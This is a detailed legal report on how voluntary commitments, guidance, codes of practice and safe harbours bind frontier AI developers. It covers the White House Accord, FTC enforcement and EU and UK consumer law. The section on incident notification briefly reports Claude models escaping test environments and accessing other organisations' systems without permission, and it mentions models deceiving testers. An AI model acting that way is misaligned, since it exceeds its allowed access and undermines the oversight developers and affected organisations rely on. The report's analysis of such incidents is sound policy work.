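# How far voluntary commitments, guidance, codes of practice and safe harbours legally bind frontier AI developers

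## What it means for a safety rule to bind an AI developer

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments want them to test new models for dangerous abilities, add safeguards before release and report serious incidents. Some of these requirements are in statutes, but many more are in public pledges by the companies, guidance from regulators, codes of practice, and safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it takes specified precautions.

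Much of this material is soft law, meaning written norms that guide conduct but do not by themselves create a legal duty a court will enforce. Published definitions tend to rule out only direct enforcement. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, describes norms that lack "direct legal enforcement". Carlos Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, describe programmes whose expectations are "not directly enforceable by the government". Both wordings leave room for indirect enforcement, which raises most of the legal questions about soft law.

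Soft law makes up most of AI governance by volume. Gutierrez and Marchant counted 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019, and only about 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Their count ends before frontier developers began making safety pledges to governments. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined places that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample put a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

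Figures like these depend on classifying every provision as either "binding" or "non-binding". This classification works for a survey but is too coarse to predict what happens to a company that ignores a particular text.

### Five kinds of legal force

A text creates a duty when failing to do what it requires is itself a breach of the law. For example, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, so a provider that runs no evaluation has broken the law even if the model never harms anyone.

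Other texts, such as Britain's Highway Code, count only as evidence of whether someone met a duty imposed elsewhere. Lord Elwyn-Jones, a former Lord Chancellor, explained in the House of Lords that the Code does not have the force of law, though courts can take breaches of it into account (UK Parliament, 1988). Similarly, breaching a code issued under the Animal Welfare Act 2006 does not by itself make a person liable to proceedings, but a prosecutor can rely on the breach as tending to establish liability for an offence under the Act.

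A text can also shift the burden of proof, usually through a rebuttable presumption, under which a court or regulator treats a fact as established until the other side disproves it. Harmonised standards have this effect in EU law. A European standards body writes these technical standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that meets it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The difference between providing evidence and shifting the burden matters a good deal for frontier AI, because methods for measuring whether a model's safeguards are adequate are still immature, and when neither side can prove the point, the side that carries the burden loses.

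A regulator that publishes how it will use its powers limits its freedom, because English courts expect a public body to follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to. Even if the policy puts no duty on a company, the company can seek judicial review if the regulator fines it for doing what the policy described as acceptable. In a judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully.

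Finally, a text can make a company answerable for its own statements. Suppose a developer tells customers and investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities, and it does not. Consumer protection and securities law deal with misleading statements and can apply without an AI statute. The strength of a claim depends on the wording. A promise to "take safety seriously" gives a claimant much weaker grounds than a promise to run a particular test before every release.

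The same document can have more than one of these effects, and can gain new ones even if its text stays the same. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. It starts out as a statement for which the company may be answerable. If a legislature then requires the company to follow its framework, the framework defines what that legal duty requires. Pasqua describes a slower version of this process in the EU, where ideas from expert ethics guidelines published in 2019 later became requirements of the AI Act.

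### Four instruments and their neighbours

A voluntary commitment is a public pledge by a company, often made to a government, that no law required it to make. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is a recent example. A commitment is voluntary if the company chooses to take it on, even if officials drafted it. If a developer instead makes the same promise as a term of a government purchase contract, the government can sue on the contract, and the promise is no longer soft law.

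Regulator guidance sets out how a public authority interprets the law or will use its powers, so it depends on the authority having a law to interpret or powers to use. Guidance can look like legislation to the people who receive it, and the House of Lords Constitution Committee has objected to governments using it to fill gaps in bills. "Guidance is not legislation and should not be treated as such," the committee wrote, in a passage that appears in Public Law for Everyone's *House of Lords Constitution Committee reports on Delegated Powers* (2018). Some UK statutes oblige certain bodies to "have regard to" guidance. In a Lords debate available from Parallel Parliament (2023), one speaker said that such bodies may depart from the guidance if their reasons can survive judicial review, but that 99% of people and organisations treat it as mandatory. The 99% figure was rhetorical, but the legal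 point is sound, and it applies to a private AI company only if a statute requires the company to have regard to the guidance.

A statutory code of practice is a code made under a statute that also sets out the consequences of following the code or departing from it. Many documents called codes of practice have no such provision behind them, so the title doesn't show whether a code is statutory. In the 1988 exchange, the Lord Advocate, Lord Cameron of Lochbroom, told peers to look at the "trigger clause", the provision in the parent Act under which a minister or regulator issues the code. He said new government drafting guidance was meant to make the code's legal effect, "if any", apparent from that clause. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a hybrid, because companies choose whether to sign it but the AI Act lets signatories use it to demonstrate compliance.

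A safe harbour protects a company from liability, wholly or partly, if it does specified things. A statutory code can contain a safe harbour if the parent Act treats compliance with the code as compliance with the law. Departing from a statutory code may count against a company in court, whereas falling outside a safe harbour only leaves the company without that defence, as if the safe harbour had never existed. A safe harbour therefore does little for a company that would face no serious liability without it. A rebuttable presumption of compliance gives weaker protection than a full safe harbour, because the other side can disprove it.

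### Enforcement, challenge and amendment

Three practical tests make it possible to compare these instruments across legal systems.

The test of enforcement is who can act against a company that departs from the text, and what sanction they can seek or impose. That might be a regulator with the power to fine, a prosecutor, an injured person with a claim for damages, or nobody.

The test of challenge is who can take the text itself, or a decision based on it, to court. Developers may want to challenge a rule as unlawful or unreasonable, while campaign groups may think it too weak. Judicial review is available against public bodies, so it generally offers no way to contest a company's own pledge.

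The test of amendment is who can change the text and how long that takes. In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, the UK's minister for AI, Narayan (2026), reported that the length of the hacking and other cyber tasks that frontier models finish reliably had been doubling every five months since late 2024, and that recent models were well ahead of that pace. Doubling every five months means growth of about fivefold in a year and nearly 28-fold in two. A danger threshold that Parliament took two years to revise would be badly out of date for most of the time it was in force. However, anyone who can tighten a rule quickly can usually loosen it quickly too.

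### The statutes in the background

How much force a soft instrument has often depends on the statute behind it, and here the EU, California and the UK differ sharply.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations belongs to this class. It leaves most of the technical detail to other instruments.

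California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties for breach. As Schwab and colleagues note, its duties centre on "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", terms with no direct counterpart in the EU regime.

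The UK has no equivalent. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 the government had not introduced a frontier AI bill. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, set out the government's plans on 12 October, which included stronger cyber defences and preparation for incidents involving AI agents, but no such bill. A month later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stated in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of any requirement for safety evidence before release and of any power to halt deployment. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected both a new frontier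 AI law and a legal duty of independent testing before release, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

Reynolds argued that a country that legislates alone might lose access to the newest models. Officials also feared that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could lose its early access to American systems if the government created a regulator. AISI tests frontier models for the government by agreement with the developers. The select committee drew the opposite lesson from that dependence, since a company that cooperates voluntarily can stop. There is a little evidence on the size of the access problem. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research that found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The gap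 is modest, although neither figure measures what would happen if independent testing became a condition of release.

Two other proposals do not change the answer. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In October, the government also tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith, a critic of the amendment, read it as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, at least where an essential service depends on the model. Narayan had described the aim more narrowly, as better protection of essential services against AI-related risks. Even on Smith's reading,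 the amendment would reach developers as suppliers to those services, which falls short of a general safety regime for frontier models.

In the meantime, frontier developers are still subject to UK law. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules already apply to AI systems. None of these rules imposes a general requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities before release.

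### One requirement in four forms

A simple safety rule might require a developer to test each new model for hacking ability before release, and to put safeguards in place before releasing any model whose ability is above a set level. If a statute imposed this requirement directly, a developer that skipped the test would be in breach on the day it released the model. The table applies the three tests to softer forms of the same requirement, and its challenge column is based on UK public law.

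| Form | Who can enforce it | Who can challenge it in court | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Nobody directly; consumer or investor authorities if the company misleads people about its testing | Generally nobody, because there is no public decision to review | The company, at once |
| Guidance | The regulator, through the statute that the guidance explains | Companies and others with a sufficient interest, by judicial review | The regulator, often after consultation |
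| Statutory code | The regulator or a prosecutor, through the parent Act | Companies and others with a sufficient interest, by judicial review | A minister or regulator, by the procedure in the Act, which may include laying a draft before Parliament |
| Safe harbour | Nobody; the company simply loses its protection | Depends on whether Parliament or a public body set the conditions | Parliament, or a body that Parliament has authorised to set the conditions |

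As a pledge, the requirement might read: *we will test every new model for hacking ability and will not release one above level X without safeguards*. If the company skips the test, the government that received the pledge can complain in public or cooperate with the company less, but it cannot fine the company for breaking its promise. The company does take on legal risk if it keeps telling customers that it tests every model, because that statement is now false. A company that openly withdraws the pledge before releasing the model avoids most of this risk. Where a law like SB 53 applies and the promise is part of the company's safety framework, skipping the test can also breach the legal duty to follow the framework.

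In guidance, the regulator would instead write that it is unlikely to accept that a developer has assessed its model's risks if the developer has not tested for hacking ability. To penalise a company that skipped the test, the regulator must show that the company breached the underlying statutory duty to assess risks. The company can answer that it met the duty another way, perhaps by relying on results from a nearly identical earlier model. Without an underlying duty, the guidance is only advice. This is roughly AISI's position, since it can publish testing methods but, as the select committee stressed, is not a regulator.

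A statutory code might sit under an Act that requires developers to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm. The code might list the hacking test as one such step, and the trigger clause might allow a court to take any departure from the code into account. Skipping the test would still not be an offence in itself. But if the regulator brought a case for failure to take reasonable steps, the missing test would be part of its evidence, and the company would in practice have to explain what it did instead. A stricter clause could require the company to prove that its alternative was as good as the test, which could be very hard without an agreed measure of equivalence.

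Under a safe harbour, a developer that runs the test, and adds safeguards to any model above level X, would not be liable for damage caused by hackers who misuse the model. A developer that skips the test and releases its model anyway would not be penalised for doing so, but it could not rely on the safe harbour if it were sued. If criminals used the model to break into a hospital's network, for example, the hospital could sue, but it would still have to prove its case under ordinary negligence law, including that the developer owed it a duty of care and that the developer's carelessness caused the loss. A developer that thinks such a claim unlikely to succeed has little legal reason to run the test.

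## Voluntary commitments made to governments

Frontier developers have made three prominent sets of safety commitments to governments. Seven companies made the first to the White House in July 2023. Sixteen made the second to the British and South Korean governments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and six signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. No statute makes any of the three binding, so any legal force they have must come from general law and depends heavily on what the companies promised.

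### The wording of the three texts

The 2023 text lists eight commitments. Among other things, the companies promised to have internal and outside teams probe their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, report publicly on what their models can do, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticises much of the wording as vague. For example, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company with such a team could claim to do.

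The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, so a company that trailed its rivals could release its best model yet without being bound by them. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced one.

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul, signatories went further on one point by promising to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. However, each company sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it explains the change publicly.

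The Accord, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is a single page of text and a page of signatures. It consists mainly of four layers of controls, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces in large part:

1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to ensure that models do not hack other systems.
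2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later White House statements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the text, companies "should" establish the four layers, although the signatories also committed to doing so. Some news reports describe the layers as mandatory.

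| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | 16 at first | 6 |
| Outside scrutiny | External teams probe models for dangerous abilities | Companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Condition for stopping | None | Risks that the company cannot keep below its own thresholds | None among the four layers |
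| Deadline in the text | None | Safety framework due by February 2025 | None |
| Provision for later change | Companies intend to keep the commitments until regulation covers the same issues | Companies may change their approach if they explain why | Possible later codification in law |

The companies and the administration's AI task force added dates to the Accord on 3 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker promise about board oversight. They "committed to" having the minimum standards in place but only "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same date, according to the White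 House statement available in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

### Whether the Accord is a contract

The Accord's promise on auditing is the best candidate for enforcement, because an outsider could find out whether a company has an auditor. Under it, companies should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection work properly. Suppose a signatory still has no auditor in February 2027, and someone sues it for breach of contract.

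The claimant's first difficulty would be intention. American courts can enforce a promise even if the parties never thought about legal enforcement, but not if the parties showed that they meant it to have no legal effect. Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. He presumably meant the phrase to make the Accord sound stronger, but it would help the company in court, since people rarely call a promise morally binding if they think it is legally binding. Observers also understood the Accord as self-regulation, and Londono (2026) welcomed it as such in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

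English courts have dealt with a similar phrase. In *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (1925), a carbon paper manufacturer and its American distributor had written that their agreement was an honourable pledge and not a legal one. The House of Lords held that the agreement did not bind them, but that the individual orders the manufacturer had accepted under it were contracts. The same distinction would apply to AI audits. A developer's engagement letter with an auditor is an ordinary contract, but normally only the developer and the auditor can sue on it.

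A contract also needs consideration, which means each side must give something in return for what the other gives. It is hard to identify anything the government gave. The Accord leaves open later laws or regulations on the same subject, so the companies did not get a promise that the government would refrain from regulating them. They may have hoped for lighter treatment, but that hope does not count as consideration. A claimant might do better to argue that the six companies exchanged promises with each other, each accepting audits because its rivals did. The natural claimant would then be a competitor, and the companies would have a reason to deny that they had exchanged promises, because agreements between competitors can break antitrust law.

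The terms must also be certain enough for a court to apply. The auditing sentence doesn't specify how often the auditor should report, what it may inspect, or what happens if it finds that the controls do not work. Courts can fill modest gaps by asking what is reasonable, and in a dispute about a financial audit they could draw on long-established practice. Audits of AI safety controls have no comparable practice, so a court would largely have to invent the standard. The December statement makes the commitment more certain by giving a date for hiring the auditor. But as Stan points out, there is no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could hire an auditor on time and receive no report for years.

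It is also unclear who could sue. The US government is the obvious candidate, because the president signed the document, but its lawyers would have to show that he was making a contract and not announcing a policy. Members of the public would have a weaker case. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let public health facilities sue drug manufacturers for overcharging them in breach of pricing agreements with the federal government. Those agreements were formal, and the facilities were among the buyers they protected. The Court relied on the agreements repeating statutory duties that Congress had left the government to enforce, so the case does not exactly match the Accord. Even without such a statute, American courts generally presume that members of the public cannot enforce a company's contract with the government unless the parties intended them to.

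A contract claim would therefore probably fail. Later statements can make the terms more precise, as the December one did, but that would not supply the missing exchange or an intention to be bound.

### Whether reliance could make it enforceable

American courts sometimes enforce a promise even when the other side gave nothing in return. Under promissory estoppel, a claimant must show that the company made a clear promise, that the claimant relied on it in a way the company should have expected, and that only enforcing the promise can avoid injustice.

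If the government sued over the missing auditor, it might argue that it had held back from regulating because the companies promised to arrange audits. That would be difficult to prove, because Trump was already resisting calls for new AI safety rules before the companies signed.

A business customer could have a better case because it could show that it relied on the promise and lost a measurable sum. A hospital group, for example, might choose one signatory's model over a cheaper rival because of the promised audit, then have to pay for a replacement when no audit takes place. The company would answer that the word "should" falls short of a clear promise, and that a careful buyer would have put the audit in the purchase contract. Many commercial contracts also contain a clause saying the written terms are the whole agreement, which makes it harder to rely on anything the company said elsewhere.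 Even if the hospital group won, the court could award only the cost of switching and not order the company to have the audit done.

American courts have been cautious about applying the doctrine to corporate assurances, even when a public body gave up something valuable. Ypsilanti Township in Michigan granted General Motors tax reductions for a car plant, and the company later decided to move production to Texas. A trial judge held General Motors to its statements about keeping jobs in the township. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the decision in 1993, treating those statements as the optimistic talk common among companies seeking tax relief. The federal government gave up nothing comparable to the township's tax revenue for the Accord.

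The argument would be even weaker in England, where a claimant might try to enforce the Seoul commitments. Since *Combe v Combe* (1951), English courts have generally allowed promissory estoppel only as a defence, so it cannot be the sole basis of a claim. In either country, it is unreasonable to rely on a promise after the company has openly withdrawn it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its unilateral commitments to pause.

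### How far companies kept the 2023 commitments

Companies may keep promises that no court would enforce, perhaps to protect their reputations or avoid regulation. Wang and colleagues tested whether companies do so by scoring all 16 that had signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a quotation from the text, and gave a company one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. They used documents available by 31 December 2024 and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

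The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies that signed earlier tended to do better. The six top scorers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) all signed in July 2023 and each scored at least 60%, so the other ten must have averaged less than 48%.

This gap is weak evidence that signing early made companies more careful. The same six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and several were already publishing detailed safety documents. Apple did not sign until July 2024, so it had about five months to produce evidence before the cut-off.

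Scores were especially low for the security of model weights. This matters because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average for this commitment was 17%, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, of the 16 companies, scored above zero. The three indicators were cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.

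A company could score zero on this commitment because it had poor security, because it had good security but kept the details from potential attackers, or because it largely did not develop models and had few weights to protect. The companies promised to publish evidence of what they had done only in the commitment on public reporting, so a low score does not establish that a company broke a promise.

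The scores can also be too high, because a company earned a point by publishing a document that described the right practice, and the researchers could not check whether its staff followed it. The study also does not show how much the commitments changed what companies did. A company that already tested its models in June 2023 would score well for continuing to do so. The study does establish that, well over a year after most companies signed, nearly half of what they had promised could not be confirmed by an outsider.

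Wang and colleagues conclude that future commitments should be specific, suited to each company's role, and open to public verification. The Accord only partly meets the last recommendation. An external auditor could see what public documents leave out, but the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers includes publishing them.

### Pledges as government coercion

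A pledge can also end up in court because of how officials obtained it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, sued Maria Vullo, New York's former financial regulator. It alleged that she had pressed insurers to cut ties with the group because of its political views, and had offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may try to persuade companies but may not threaten them with legal consequences to suppress someone's speech.

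To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company understood the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that Trump "extracted" the Accord from the companies. A court would need more than that description to find coercion, such as evidence that an official had threatened to cancel contracts or open investigations unless a company signed.

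*Vullo* also protects only speech. Hiring an auditor is business conduct, so a company that felt pressured into it would get little help from the case. A pledge to stop a model from discussing certain subjects would be more open to challenge, although courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output. Users who lost access to that output would have trouble suing. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that social media users and two states could not sue because they had not adequately linked the moderation they complained of to pressure from federal officials. AI users would have to show that a restriction came from the government rather than the developer's own judgement.

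### Pledges as agreements between competitors

Antitrust law is a more practical concern, because the Accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. It covers informal understandings as well as contracts, so the companies could not defend themselves by pointing out that the Accord is only morally binding.

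The legal risk depends largely on what the companies agree at those meetings. If each company promises to hire an auditor, they can still compete on price, quality and release dates, and a court would probably find the arrangement reasonable. An agreement not to release models above a certain level of ability until a shared test exists would be far riskier, because it directly limits what customers can buy.

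Good intentions would not be a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act does not let an industry decide that competition itself is dangerous. Standards can also exclude rivals. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Court upheld liability against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting with voters to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. A small AI developer could bring a similar complaint if the six signatories wrote an audit standard that only very large companies could afford.

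These risks lay behind a 2026 dispute over whether AI companies should have an antitrust waiver for safety work. The president cannot grant a general waiver by signing an accord. The Justice Department can state in a letter that it does not currently intend to challenge a proposed arrangement, but state attorneys general could still sue, and so could private parties, who can claim triple damages. Full immunity would require legislation.

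Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial preparedness, gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence purposes. Among other conditions, the attorney general must find that the companies could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with a less anticompetitive arrangement. Signing voluntary commitments at the White House does not by itself meet these conditions.

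The case for a waiver is therefore strongest if developers want to slow down together. Existing law probably allows them to share audit methods and warnings about dangerous model behaviour, though cautious company lawyers may still prefer a written assurance.

### The demand for immediate notification

In October 2026 the federal task force demanded that developers notify it immediately of incidents, although none of the Accord's four layers includes a duty to report incidents to the government. The demand came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents, as Mascellino noted.

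Trump announced the new task force on 4 October, with the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as its leader (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It had adopted a charter by the middle of the month (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). A charter can organise officials' work but cannot create duties for private companies, because the president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to impose them. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1952 when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

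Existing statutes could supply some of that authority. President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to require reports from developers of the largest models, under an executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. Another president could try the same while Congress keeps the relevant powers in force. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for reports within 72 hours, but only from organisations in critical sectors and only about certain cyber incidents. It would probably not cover a model that deceives its testers without breaching any computer system. The government could also require notification in its purchase contracts, though this would bind only the developers that sell to it.

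Unless the task force has a power of this kind, its "mandate" is a request, and a developer that ignores it breaks no federal law. The developer might still comply, since it may depend on the same administration for contracts, export licences and goodwill. If it replies, it has to be truthful, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime even when the company had no duty to answer.

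## When a public safety statement can be enforced: consumer, investor and negligence law

A pledge that is not an enforceable contract can still make the company that publicised it liable. Consumer law prohibits statements that mislead buyers, and securities law prohibits statements that mislead investors. In a negligence case, the pledge can be used as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

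### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a company made a representation or left something out, that this was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, as Brinsa explains in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026).

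Suppose a developer makes three statements on its product page: "we take safety seriously", "we test every model for hacking ability before release", and "we will never release a model above level X without safeguards". The developer then releases an untested model. Outside researchers find that the model is above level X and has no safeguards.

Vague assurances are the hardest to enforce. American courts call them puffery and assume that reasonable buyers don't rely on them. Such assurances are also hard to prove false, since a company can take safety seriously and still make a bad decision. They can matter more when they appear beside specific claims, because the FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement gives.

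The claim that the company tests every model is a statement of present fact, and it became false when the untested model went on sale. The FTC generally presumes that an express claim about a product is material. It brought a similar case in 2017 against Uber, which had said it closely monitored its employees' access to riders' personal data. The FTC alleged that Uber had stopped using its automated monitoring system within a year, and Uber settled. A developer in this position would probably argue about the meaning of "test". If it had run a quick automated check, the FTC would have to show that buyers understood the word to mean something more thorough.

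Breaking a promise about the future does not prove that it was deceptive when the company made it, so the FTC would need evidence that the company never intended to keep it. It would be easier to argue that the company misled each new customer about its current policy by leaving the promise on its product page after deciding not to follow it.

A company that openly withdraws its promise faces much less legal risk, but may still face a complaint over existing customers. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It later rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it already held, and in 2004 the FTC charged it with unfair and deceptive practices. An AI customer who can cancel a subscription has a weaker complaint than Gateway's customers, who could not take their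 information back, but a customer locked into a three-year contract might have a similar complaint.

Section 5 has two large gaps in enforcing safety pledges. First, it protects people whom a statement misleads, but many potential victims of a dangerous model will never have read the developer's product page. Second, its remedies are limited. Private parties cannot sue under it, and the FTC generally cannot obtain civil penalties for a first deceptive statement. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the agency's main way of recovering money for consumers directly through the courts.

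A first case would therefore most likely end in an order about the company's future conduct. The FTC can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. If a developer accepted an order not to misrepresent its safety testing, its statements about that testing would carry far greater legal risk after that.

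### California law and the Nike case

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. It reaches further than Section 5 because private parties can sue under it and because a breach of another law can count as an unlawful practice. SB 53 separately bans certain false statements by frontier developers.

Companies sometimes argue that their public statements on social issues are political speech, which the First Amendment protects strongly even when it is mistaken. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) limits that argument in California. Marc Kasky sued Nike over press releases and letters in which it defended working conditions at its Asian suppliers. The California Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that these statements were commercial speech, which a state may penalise if it is false or misleading. The court relied on three facts: Nike was a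 business, its intended audience included customers, and it was describing its own operations in order to promote sales.

A developer's account of how it tests its models fits that description fairly well, because the developer sells the models, corporate buyers are among the account's readers, and it describes the developer's own work. A chief executive's prediction that AI could end civilisation is much closer to public debate. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal in the Nike case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the constitutional question. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether Nike's statements were false.

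Kasky could not bring the same case today. He sued on behalf of the public without claiming any loss of his own, and in 2004 California voters limited private claims to people who have lost money or property because of the practice they are suing over. A customer who paid for a model because of a false statement about its testing could still qualify. The customer could ask for an injunction and a refund, but not for damages for harm such as a cyberattack that the model made possible.

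### Broken code commitments in the EU and the UK

EU law expressly covers companies that break voluntary codes. Under Article 6(2)(b) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, breaking a commitment in a code of conduct can be a misleading practice if the company has undertaken to be bound by the code and says so in its marketing. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, not aspirational, and the breach must be likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchase or other decision they would not otherwise have made.

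The wording of each Seoul commitment matters. The promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 was firm and easy to check, while the promise to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" was neither firm nor checkable. Even the firm promise could be enforced under the directive only if the company, besides signing, told consumers that it was bound. The directive does not protect business customers, who are often the buyers with the most interest in a model's security.

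A safety framework that one company writes for itself is probably not a code of conduct in this sense. However, the directive also prohibits false information about a product or trader, so it would cover the claim to test every model even without a code. EU law on promises about the future is strictest for environmental claims. Since 27 September 2026, a company that advertises its future environmental performance has needed a detailed public plan, with measurable targets and regular checks by an independent expert. No equivalent rule applies to promises about AI safety.

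The UK copied the rule on codes into regulations in 2008, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced those regulations in April 2025. The Act still prohibits false or misleading information about a trader if it is likely to change consumers' decisions, so a developer that advertises its compliance with a code while ignoring the code can break the law. The Act also keeps the outright ban on falsely claiming to have signed a code. It greatly strengthens enforcement by letting the Competition and Markets Authority find that a company has broken consumer law, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without first going to court.

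### The FTC investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the Accord, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the investigation had begun in the summer, so the Accord did not prompt it.

On 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make executives testify. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the federal task force that demanded immediate notification of incidents. The FTC can ask a court to enforce its demands, so it can obtain much of the same information after an incident, whatever powers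 the task force itself has.

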